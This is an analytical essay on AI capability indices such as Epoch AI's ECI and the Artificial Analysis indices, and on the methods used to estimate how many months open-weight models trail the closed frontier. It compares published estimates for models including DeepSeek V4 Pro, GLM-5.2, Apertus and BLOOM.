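Here *C* is the model's capability (which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

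| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability well but saturates quickly, while WeirdML works over a wider range with less precision. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the same trade-off in designing a test of 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test is precise for models near that level and nearly useless for others. If their difficulty varies widely, only a few questions are informative about any one model.

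Unlike CAISI's points, ECI points can't be converted into odds of success at a fixed rate. Ten more ECI points multiply a model's odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by 2.2 on WeirdML.

The benchmark scores determine only the models' relative positions. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's margin of error applies to its position relative to them.

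Gringras and Salahshoor note that Epoch AI calculates ECI from each model's best score on each benchmark, at any setting. ECI therefore describes a model at its best, which may be at a level of reasoning effort that few customers pay for.

Until November 2026, Epoch AI calculated the margins of error by bootstrapping. It made hundreds of data sets by drawing from the real scores at random, with repeats, and fitted the scale to each one. A model's interval was the middle 90 per cent of its results. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September, for example, Grok 4 has an ECI of 146.9 and an interval from 145.3 to 148.5.

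Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of possible values for every capability, difficulty and slope and works out how probable each value is given the scores. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified margins of error. But the method can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1 and 99.9. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. It could do so because odds of 999 to 1 would become 9,999 to 1 if 100 per cent were replaced with 99.99 instead of 99.9.

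A model's ECI can change even if nobody retests it, because every new result can shift the whole fit. In one version of Epoch AI's data, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a score of 156.6, which made it the highest-scoring model at its release. In the September version it has 154.6, below GPT-5.3 Codex, which was already available when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out. An ECI score should therefore be quoted with the date of the data, and scores from different versions shouldn't be subtracted.

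### How fast the frontier rises

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set an ECI record when they came out, and found that the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. A line through 10 record-setting models that don't reason at length, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises 6 points a year.

Comparing these points with time horizons is one way to give them meaning. The research group METR measures an AI's time horizon as the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time people need to do them. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 ECI points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would multiply the time horizon about sevenfold each year.

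There is good evidence that progress sped up, but less agreement on when. Ho and colleagues used a computer search to find when the trend changed. The best fit was spring 2024, several months before the first reasoning models, when the frontier's growth almost doubled. However, their method also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated histories that had none. Stronger support comes from Epoch AI's April 2026 report, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which also examined METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures.

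The latest record is above the trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The line Epoch AI fitted in September predicts about 168 for that date, with a 90 per cent interval from 164 to 174. Some of the difference could come from the Bayesian method, which Epoch AI introduced the same month.

Nobody knows whether equal steps in ECI are equal steps in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI with IQ and argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size. The size of an ECI point depends on Epoch AI's choice of an S-shaped curve, and a different curve could stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another. That would change the ratio of 14 to 6, but not the order of the models or the date on which the frontier first reached a given model's level. The problem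 is therefore more serious for growth rates and score gaps than for lags.

### The two Artificial Analysis indices

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test scores. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1. Raschka explains in *AA Intelligence Index* that the tests fall into four categories, each worth a quarter of the total. Mistral Large 4, for example, scored 40.6 on knowledge work, 18.9 on coding, 13.0 on science and 31.7 on general tasks, for an average of 26.

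Anyone can check an average like this, and it needs no theory of ability. But all the models must take the same tests, and the tests have to change as models improve. Suppose a model scores 90, 80, 70 and 60 on four tests, for an average of 75. If the firm replaces the two easiest tests with new ones on which the model scores 20 and 10, its average drops to 40, although the model is the same. A rival that averages 45 on the new set would look worse than the first model if compared with its old 75, even though the rival did better on the same tests.

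datamager recovered old Artificial Analysis leaderboards from the Internet Archive and found that one version change moved the published scores by about 30 per cent on average, and by up to 50 per cent for the most affected model. datamager's own index never changes a score after publication, so old scores are safe to quote, but mistakes stay in the record, whereas Epoch AI's refitting can correct them.

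Artificial Analysis has a separate Progress Index for charts over time, which its *AI Trends* plots against release dates. The Intelligence Index works for comparing models scored on the same version of the index, while the Progress Index is better for comparing models from different years. Joining Intelligence Index scores from several versions into one line would mix changes in the models with changes in the tests.

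### Can one number stand for ability?

All these indices use a single number to summarise what a model can do. The summary can't be exact, since one model may be better at code and another at images, but it could still be close enough to be useful. There are several ways to check whether it is.

One way to check the scale is to see how well a model's overall ability predicts its score on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that their predictions explained, on average, 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the scale's accuracy because they come from the data used to fit it. Predicting METR's time horizons, which were not part of that data, is a harder test. Overall ability explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of those time horizons, compared with 75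 per cent for GPQA-Diamond alone and 62 per cent for the median single benchmark.

Indices built from different tests also agree. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares ECI with a capability measure based on other benchmarks. Across 118 model versions, the correlation between the two measures was 0.95.

The correlation of 0.95 is less impressive for comparisons at the frontier. The models came out over several years in which nearly every score rose, so almost any two measures of progress would correlate strongly. One standard deviation among these models is roughly 13 ECI points, so a correlation of 0.95 leaves a typical disagreement of about 4 points. That difference hardly matters when comparing GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are 24 points apart. But in the September data, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are all within 1.5 points of each other,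 so a different set of tests could easily rank them differently.

The main evidence against rating models with a single number is that some are much better at certain kinds of task than others. Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-Bench Verified than their overall ability predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. In an earlier analysis of nearly the same data, cited by Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI's Greg Burnham found that two numbers explained most of the variation in scores. One was close to general capability, and Burnham named the other "Claudiness", meaning good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

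Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some subjects. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these indices keep each test's difficulty and slope from the general index and recalculate each model's capability from its mathematics or software tests alone. Models can rank differently on these indices than on the general one. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a general ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A company choosing between the two for coding by general ECI would have picked the weaker one. In mathematics, Astra scored 170, a record.

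Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were more even, with mathematics scores within a point of their general scores. The subject indices can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

Cyber ability has to be measured differently because the general index contains almost no cyber tests. To calculate its Cyber ECI, Epoch AI adds 34 cyber tests and refits the whole scale. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a Cyber ECI but no general ECI. CAISI also fits cyber separately from overall capability. Since both organizations rely on general indices but make an exception for cyber, a security agency shouldn't use a general score to judge cyber ability.

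The choice of tests also affects an index in less visible ways. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence on their scale, even though the questions would be the same. They also think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI acknowledges that if open-weight developers train more for public tests than closed developers do, ECI will understate how far their models are behind closed ones. Item response theory does not remove any of these biases, because it only combines the existing scores.

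The evidence supports using one number for broad comparisons, such as between a model from 2023 and one from 2026. Scores on relevant tests are more informative when models are only a few points apart, or when comparing them for a particular job.

### Models with few scores

Epoch AI includes a model in the general index only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 per cent, after rescaling. Scores outside that range say little about a model's position. To see why, suppose a score on ARC-AGI is wrong by 3 points. The resulting error in ECI is approximately

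error in ECI = error in score / (α × *p* × (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the score as a fraction. For a model that scores 50 per cent, the error is about 0.6 ECI points. For one that scores 95 per cent, it is 3 points.

Four scores are enough to list a model but not to place it precisely. If a model's particular strengths and weaknesses cause each test to misplace it by about 6 points in a random direction, the average over four tests would still be off by about 3 points, and halving that error would take 16 tests. The width of real intervals varies a lot. In the September data, the interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max runs from 140.5 to 157.8, while Grok 4's is about 3 points wide. At 14 points a year, Qwen3-Max's interval covers 15 months of frontier progress. It may be this wide because the model has few scores or because its scores disagree with each other.

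The interval also doesn't cover every kind of error. If a developer publishes four flattering results and nobody else tests the model, the scores may agree closely and give a narrow interval around a number that is too high. Epoch AI reduces this risk for prominent models by running its own tests and collecting independent results.

Publicly trained models are more likely to lack scores. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI said it prioritises frontier models and that coverage of smaller ones is "spottier". Public projects also put effort into tests that a general capability index may not include, such as BLOOM's translation tests and Apertus's SwitzerlandQA. Epoch AI acknowledges that a specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

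### Composite scores for Apertus and BLOOM

Neither Apertus nor BLOOM has an ECI in the September 2026 data. BLOOM is missing because the data leaves out every model released before 2023. Epoch AI's report on acceleration extended the index back to March 2022, but only by adding a result for GPT-3.5. Apertus is recent enough to be included, so Epoch AI probably didn't have enough suitable scores for it.

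CAISI's published charts compare only US and Chinese models, so they exclude both. It is unclear whether Artificial Analysis has scored either. A score for Apertus on the current Intelligence Index would have limited value anyway, because Mistral Large 4 scores only 26 and Apertus, a much weaker model, would be close to the floor.

The base models' MMLU scores allow a rough guess at where Apertus would stand on ECI. Epoch AI does a larger version of this calculation for the whole table.

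| Model | MMLU | MMLU corrected for guessing | Odds | ECI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.3 | 77.7% | 3.5 | 129.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9 | 67.9% | 2.1 | 125.5 |
| Apertus 70B | 65.2 | 53.6% | 1.2 | about 121 (inferred) |

Qwen and Llama differ by 3.6 ECI points and by a factor of 1.65 in odds, which implies a slope of 0.14 log-odds per ECI point. Llama's odds are 1.83 times those of Apertus, which corresponds to a gap of 4.3 ECI points at that slope.

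Quoting this figure as an ECI score would be misleading, because it rests on a single test and two reference models, each with an interval about 7 or 8 points wide. If Qwen's ECI were 2 points higher or lower, the estimate for Apertus would be 119 or 124. If Qwen had seen some of the MMLU questions in training, Apertus's true position would be lower than estimated. MMLU also doesn't measure Apertus's ability in most of the languages it was built to handle.

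Even so, the estimate is good enough to rule out that Apertus was at the frontier when it came out. Apertus would have to score about 5 points above the estimate to match the first version of GPT-4, at 126.2, and almost 30 points above it to match GPT-5, which led the index at the time. An error of almost 30 points in the calculation is not plausible.

Getting a proper score for Apertus would not cost much. Anyone can download the model and run it on tests that many other models have taken, under the same conditions as those models. The most useful tests are those on which it would score between about 20 and 80 per cent. Ten such tests would place it far more precisely than MMLU alone. GPQA would add little, because Apertus scores close to chance on it.

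## The lag in months

With models from different years on one scale, an analyst can look up when the frontier first stood at a trailing model's score. The lag is the time from that date to the trailing model's release:

lag = *D* − *T*

Here *D* is the model's release date, and *T* is the date on which a closed model first scored at least as high. yaroslavvb calculates the lag this way, and so does *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which sets *D* to the day the weights become public.

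For example, Amazon released the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. Ergo scored 323 on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis calculates with item response theory. Claude Fable 5 was the first closed model to reach that level, 175 days earlier, and that interval is Ergo's lag. The score gap is instead measured against Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index in early December with 368, 45 points above Ergo.

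### Lag at release and lag today

The lag of open-weight models behind the frontier grows every day until a new open-weight model beats the current best. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, Raschka counted 93 days, because another 29 days had passed and no open-weight model had beaten it. If *D* is the release date and *T* is the date the frontier reached the same score, the lag at release is *D* − *T*, and the lag today is today's date minus *T*.

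Some published averages measure the lag only when a model is released, while others measure it every day. Suppose open-weight developers set a new record every four months, each time with a model two months behind the frontier. The average lag at release is two months. Between releases the lag grows from two months to six, so the average over all days is four. In Epoch AI's May data, Kimi K2.5 led the open-weight models from 27 January to 7 April, and its lag grew by ten weeks in that time. This growth between releases is one reason Epoch AI's daily average is longer than the 2 to 3.5 months that yaroslavvb found for recent releases.

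The average lag also depends on which trailing models count. yaroslavvb includes only releases that beat every earlier open-weight model, which leaves 23 of 324. Averaging over all 324 would show how far behind a typical open-weight model is, and the lag would be much longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI looked only at models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card and found that they matched the frontier within a year.

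Subtracting one lag from another can mislead. Raschka puts the leading US and Chinese open-weight models about three months apart, because Ergo was 177 days behind on 3 December and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93. That 84-day difference is the time between the two closed models they match. Ergo itself came out only 27 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro, which outscores it. The US therefore trailed China by less than a month, unless another Chinese open-weight model had reached a score of 323 before November.

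### First match and trend line

The formula needs a date for *T*, and different methods give different dates. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, is an example of how much the dates can differ. Epoch AI's September data lists it with an ECI of 157.3 and a release date of 16 July 2026.

| Method | Date the closed frontier reached 157.3 | Lag of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| First match, all closed models | 5 March 2026 (GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6) | 4.4 months |
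| First match, without OpenAI's Pro tier | 23 April 2026 (GPT-5.5, 158.7) | 2.8 months |
| Trend line through 13 record-setting models | about 10 February 2026 | 5.1 months |

The release date is also uncertain. In July, AISI wrote that Moonshot had announced it planned to release the weights at the end of the month. Measuring from that date adds about two weeks to the lag in each row.

First match is the simplest method, and anyone can check its result from the closed model's name and release date. Its weakness is that the frontier rises in steps, so a small difference in score can change the lag by weeks or months. If Kimi K3 had scored 1.3 points higher, it would have passed GPT-5.4 Pro, and its lag would have dropped by seven weeks. The margin of error on its score is about 2.5 points either way. First match gives a lag of 7.1 months at the bottom of that range and 2.8 months at the top.

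A trend line smooths out the steps. The analyst fits a straight line, score = *a* + *b* × time, to the models that set records, and works out when the line reached the trailing model's score *s*:

lag = *D* − (*s* − *a*) / *b*

For the 13 reasoning models that set ECI records up to June 2026, *b* is about 14 points a year. Each extra point on Kimi K3's score would therefore shorten its lag by 26 days, with no sudden jumps. The method can also measure how far a model is ahead of its time. For example, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks. First match can show only that a record-setting model has no lag.

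But the line may give a date by which no closed model had reached the score. On 10 February 2026, for example, the best closed model scored 156.2, about a point below Kimi K3. The method also assumes that closed models will keep following the same straight line. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November about 6 points above it, which is five months of progress at the fitted pace. If closed models stay that far above the old line, it will date their scores too late and understate how far other models lag behind them.

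### Threshold crossings

A different method measures the lag at each score level. The analysis of 17 public and held-out benchmarks set thresholds on each test, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time from when the first closed model crossed each threshold to when the first open-weight model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. If the same closed and open-weight models are the first to cross several thresholds on one benchmark, the analysts count the pair only once.

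This method tends to give longer times than first match. In a hypothetical example, the best open-weight model scores 38 per cent on a test until December, when a new one scores 56.

| Threshold | First closed model | First open-weight model | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | January | December | 11 months |
| 45% | March | December | 9 months |
| 50% | June | December | 6 months |
| 55% | September | December | 3 months |

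If the September model scored 58, the new open-weight model is three months behind by first match, but the average wait is more than seven months. Both figures are correct, because the frontier reached the new model's level three months earlier, while people who needed an open-weight model that could score 40 per cent waited eleven months for one.

One reader of the 17-benchmark analysis asked why it showed Kimi K2.5 as ten months behind on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. The analysts replied that the model itself was less than ten months behind, but that it was the first open-weight model to cross a threshold closed models had passed about ten months before.

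### Looking backward and looking forward

An analyst can date a lag by its start or its end. The backward-looking lag starts from an open-weight model and measures how long before its release a model first reached the same level of ability. The forward-looking lag starts from a closed model and measures how long an open-weight model took to match it.

Two ways of measuring the lag can give very different results for the same release. According to TIME, Epoch AI reported in 2024 that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Raschka puts the same model 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, counting back to the release of GPT-4o in May. The closed frontier had risen by less than 3 ECI points between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so scoring slightly above GPT-4 was enough to shorten Llama's measured lag by more than a year.

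Security agencies need a forecast, so they mostly want the forward-looking lag. Nobody can measure this lag for a closed model until an open-weight model matches it. As of 3 December 2026, no open-weight model had reached Claude Fable 5.2's score, so its lag could not yet be measured.

Leaving out unfinished waits makes the average too short. Suppose three closed models come out on 1 January, and open-weight models match them after 3, 6 and 12 months. The true average is seven months, but an analyst who calculates it in August has only the first two waits and gets four and a half. Recent closed models always cause this problem, because only their short waits can have ended. One remedy is to enter the third model as "more than seven months" and use the statistics that medical researchers apply to patients who are still alive when a trial ends. The 17-benchmark analysis instead groups each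 wait by the open-weight model's release date. This makes the latest figures comparable with earlier ones, but they describe only the waits that have ended.

After a large jump by a closed model, the forward-looking and backward-looking lags can differ for months. Suppose open-weight models trail the cyber trend by a steady six months, and a closed model arrives seven months ahead of that trend, as Mythos Preview did. The trend reaches the new level after seven months and open-weight models reach it six months later, so the forward-looking lag is 13 months. For the first six months after the jump, a backward-looking chart would still show a six-month lag.

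### Lucky first crossers

Luck also affects every method that relies on the first model to reach a score. Suppose ten closed models all have a true ability of 48 per cent on a test, and chance moves each measured score by about 2 points. Each model has a 16 per cent chance of scoring 50 or more, so there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one does. With two open-weight models of the same ability, that chance is only 29 per cent. The closed group will probably reach 50 per cent first, even though its models are no better.

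This bias lengthens the measured lag of open-weight models, and is worst on small tests and when many models score about the same. It affects a trend line less, because one lucky score moves the line only slightly.

### How sure a match has to be

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate deals with chance directly. It compares the best open-weight model with the closed frontier on each day from 1 January to 28 May:

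1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far.
2. Compare it with each model that has led the frontier, using bootstrap samples of the benchmark scores.
3. Find the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.
4. Count the days since then.

In the second step, Epoch AI makes a paired comparison, taking both models' scores from the same sample. If a sample happens to contain several very hard tests, they affect both models, and much of the effect cancels out.

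"Not significantly better" means that the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. Suppose it beats a closed model from August in 70 per cent of them, one from November in 8 per cent and one from February in 2 per cent. By the 5 per cent rule it has caught up with the November model, although it probably scores lower than that model. If catching up instead requires a higher point estimate, it has caught up only with the August model, and its lag is three months longer.

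On the real data, the average lag is four months under the 5 per cent rule and six months under the stricter rule. Most people who quote the four-month figure don't mention the rule, though using the stricter one adds two months.

The 5 per cent rule also favours models whose scores are imprecise. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of 1 point, the open-weight model can score about 1.6 points lower and still count as level. At 14 points a year, that takes about six weeks off its lag. With a standard error of 3 points, the allowance is 4.9 points, or more than four months. A developer could therefore seem closer to the frontier because few people had tested its model.

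Some allowance is justified because, if two models are truly equal, chance puts the open-weight one lower about half the time, and the strict rule then counts it as still behind. But an allowance of 5 per cent goes much further than correcting for this, since it counts the models as matched unless the data nearly rule that out. The four-month figure is better read as the shortest lag reasonably consistent with the scores, and six months as the central estimate.

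GPT-4 is an example of the allowance's effect. In its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2 as catching up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 had an ECI of 125 and GPT-4 had 126. In the September 2026 data, the first open-weight model with a higher point estimate than GPT-4 is Llama 3.1 405B, after 16 months.

### Checking the lag against the score gap

The score gap provides a check that doesn't depend on the 5 per cent rule. On a chart of score against time, the area between the closed and open-weight lines can be cut into vertical strips, each as tall as the score gap on one day. It can also be cut into horizontal strips, each as long as the lag at one score. The area is the same either way, so, apart from the edges of the chart,

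average lag ≈ average score gap / frontier's growth per year

Epoch AI found that the gap averaged 8 ECI points between January and May 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that is about seven months, with an interval of six months to a little over nine. This agrees much better with the strict rule's six months than with four months.

The October 2025 estimate fails the check by more. It covers January 2023 to October 2025 and gives an average lag of 3.5 months and an average gap of 7 points. The frontier rose about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 Pro, and at that rate a 7-point gap would be a lag of about nine months. The gap is very uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 14 points, and the edges of the chart may also contribute to the difference. But the allowance for chance probably explains much of it, because scores for older models have wide margins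 of error.

The check assumes that an ECI point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, which Epoch AI intends but nobody can confirm.

### Published estimates

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, reporting Epoch AI, 2024 | best open models of 2024 | about 12 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
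| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index, selected releases since May 2024 | about 2 to 6 months at release |
| AISI, July 2026 | cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The rows don't form a time series. Epoch AI's October estimate is 3.5 months, which its headline rounds to "around 3", and the May report describes its own figure of four months as slightly larger. This is weak evidence that the lag grew, because four months is well inside the October interval and the two estimates average over different things. The October estimate averages over score levels, so a period in which the frontier hardly rose counts for little, while the May estimate weights every day equally.

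Missing scores can also distort the latest figures. In October 2025 Epoch AI had too few results to give an ECI to recent open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, and warned that this probably made the current gap look larger than it was.

Raschka's range comes from the lags of individual flagship releases, which were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek R1 and 175 for Ergo. Each lag is measured at release, so a daily average for the same period would be longer.

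For cyber, AISI compared its range with the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. The comparison suggests the lag had narrowed, because AISI ran similar tests both times. Public and held-out tests also give different lags, so any estimate depends on its mix of the two.

### Why a month is not a constant unit

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. The next-longest leads were 98 days for o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Seventeen models took the lead between Claude 3 Opus and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

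During GPT-4's long lead, a lag in months gave almost no information about the difference in ability. GPT-4 has an ECI of 126.2 in the September data. An open-weight model released on 28 February 2024 with a score of 126.0 would have been 351 days behind, while one with a score of 126.3 would have been at the frontier. No benchmark can measure a difference of 0.3 points. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, and Epoch AI ignores margins of error when it decides which model leads, so GPT-4's real lead may have lasted longer.

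A one-year lag meant a much larger gap in 2026 than in early 2024. On 14 March 2024, the frontier was 0.3 points higher than it had been twelve months before, so a model one year behind would have been level with the best for practical purposes. On 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 came out, the frontier was 15 points higher than a year earlier, and a model one year behind would have been clearly weaker.

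Epoch AI estimates that the frontier's long-run pace also increased, from about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It found a smaller acceleration, of 40 per cent, in METR's time horizons, and dated it to October 2024. A four-month lag corresponds to about 2.7 ECI points at the earlier pace and 5 at the later pace.

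The lag fell from about twelve months in 2024 to between four and six in 2026, but open-weight models may have come no closer to the frontier in ability. At the frontier's earlier rate of 8 points a year, a twelve-month lag was a gap of 8 points, exactly the average gap that Epoch AI measured in 2026. The frontier now covers that distance in about half the time, so the same gap in points amounts to a shorter lag in months. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI made its 2024 estimate before it had built the ECI. A shorter lag proves that open-weight models are catching up only if the score gap has shrunk as well.

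Months are still the right unit for cyber defenders, who need to know how much time they have, regardless of how much progress happens in that time.

### A forecast of parity on 3 December 2026

In June 2026, charts of a shrinking lag were circulating on Twitter. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in one of these charts, which was based on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and the line of best fit reached zero around 3 December 2026.

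Dborin, a founder of Doubleword, checked the forecast by repeating the calculation for each of the 18 benchmarks whose results Artificial Analysis also publishes. The average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Much of the apparent catching up came from coding, where open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately.

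On 3 December, the day of the forecast, Raschka published a measurement that put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. The model trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 31 points, 337 to 368. Raschka used the Progress Index instead of the Intelligence Index, so this isn't an exact test of Dborin's line, but both indices come from the same firm and draw on its evaluations. The three-month lag is closer to the flat average of just under five months than to parity.

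The trend's starting point was also uncertain. On yaroslavvb's chart, which uses the Intelligence Index, the lag peaks at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. That version of the index uses tests hard enough for 2026 models, and yaroslavvb warns that older models score so low on it that their order is noisy. In Epoch AI's September data, DeepSeek V3 is only three and a half months behind by first match, level with o1-mini. A trend extrapolated from that starting point would have been much less steep. The 17-benchmark analysis even found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

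Extending a falling lag in a straight line also makes a strong assumption about speed. If the lag shrinks by five months a year, open-weight models cover 17 months of the closed frontier's progress every 12 months. On a straight line, they would keep up that pace until they drew level, and would be five months ahead a year later. That is possible, but part of a follower's speed comes from distillation and from copying methods that are known to work, and both help less as open-weight developers approach the frontier.

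## The same models under several yardsticks

Published estimates put DeepSeek V4 Pro two to eight months behind the frontier at its release in April 2026. The table lists these estimates with those for GLM-5.2, Apertus and BLOOM. An asterisk marks a lag that no source published and that is calculated here from release dates and from published scores or compute figures.

| Model | Yardstick | Source | Closed model at that level | Months behind |
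|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | benchmarks DeepSeek chose | CAISI's reading | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 |
| | Artificial Analysis index, v4.1 | yaroslavvb | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| | reasoning benchmarks | *DeepSeek-V4* | between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3 to 6 |
| | narrow cyber tasks | AISI | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| | simulated network attack | AISI | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 7 or more |
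| | overall scale | CAISI | GPT-5 | 8 |
| | ECI, 149.2 | Epoch AI | GPT-5 | 8.5* |
| | training compute, 1/52 of Grok 4's | Epoch AI | GPT-4 (date method) | 29 or 37* |
| GLM-5.2 | coding benchmarks | Z.ai, quoted by CAISI | between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 0.6 to 2* |
| | Artificial Analysis index, v4.1 | yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| | narrow cyber tasks | AISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| | cyber scale | CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4.3* |
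| | overall scale | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6.1* |
| | simulated network attack | AISI | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| | ECI, 152.0 | Epoch AI | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9* |
| Apertus 70B | ECI, about 121, inferred from an MMLU score of 65.2 | Epoch AI's scale | GPT-4 | 30* |
| | training compute, 1/79 of Grok 4's | Epoch AI | GPT-4 (date method) | 30 or 33* |
| BLOOM | HumanEval, 15.5 | Le Scao and colleagues | Codex models of 2021 | 12* |
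| | English tests in HELM | Le Scao and colleagues | GPT-3 | 26* |
| | training compute, 0.15 of PaLM's | Le Scao and colleagues | FLAN or Megatron-Turing NLG (date method) | 9, 10 or 14* |

GLM-5.2 has no compute row. Epoch AI's May data give no total even for its predecessors, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1.

### Three readings of DeepSeek's own results

Some of the disagreement about V4 Pro is over how to read DeepSeek's technical report. CAISI took the report's scores to mean that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek itself wrote that the model was 3 to 6 months behind, but only in reasoning. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, read the report as placing V4 level with models from roughly half a year earlier.

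DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning tests and fell just short of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. These results put its lag by first match between 2.1 months (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 4.4 months (GPT-5.2), so half a year is too long an estimate for reasoning. DeepSeek described the smaller V4 Flash, rather than V4 Pro, as comparable to GPT-5.2.

For agent tasks, half a year is a better estimate of the lag. On public agent benchmarks, DeepSeek found V4 Pro slightly worse than the leading closed models. In DeepSeek's internal evaluation, V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Opus 4.5, which was then five months old. DeepSeek's own results therefore suggest that V4 Pro did less well on agent tasks that outsiders can't see than on public benchmarks.

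### Where the eight months come from

CAISI's estimate uses nine tests in five domains. Opus 4.6 is the most useful comparison, because DeepSeek's own results suggested that the two models were level.

| Domain | V4 Pro's score minus Opus 4.6's, in points | Average for the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond −14 | −14 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified −5, PortBench (held-out) −16 | −10.5 |
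| Natural sciences | FrontierScience +2, GPQA-Diamond −1 | +0.5 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) −17 | −17 |
| Mathematics | OTIS AIME +5, PUMaC +1, SMT +2 | +2.7 |

With each domain weighted equally, V4 Pro trails by 7.7 points. Dropping the two held-out tests cuts the gap to 4.0 points, and dropping the cyber test as well cuts it to 0.6. This is only a rough breakdown, because CAISI fits ability estimates instead of averaging percentages, but nearly all of the gap comes from these three of the nine tests, none of which DeepSeek's report included.

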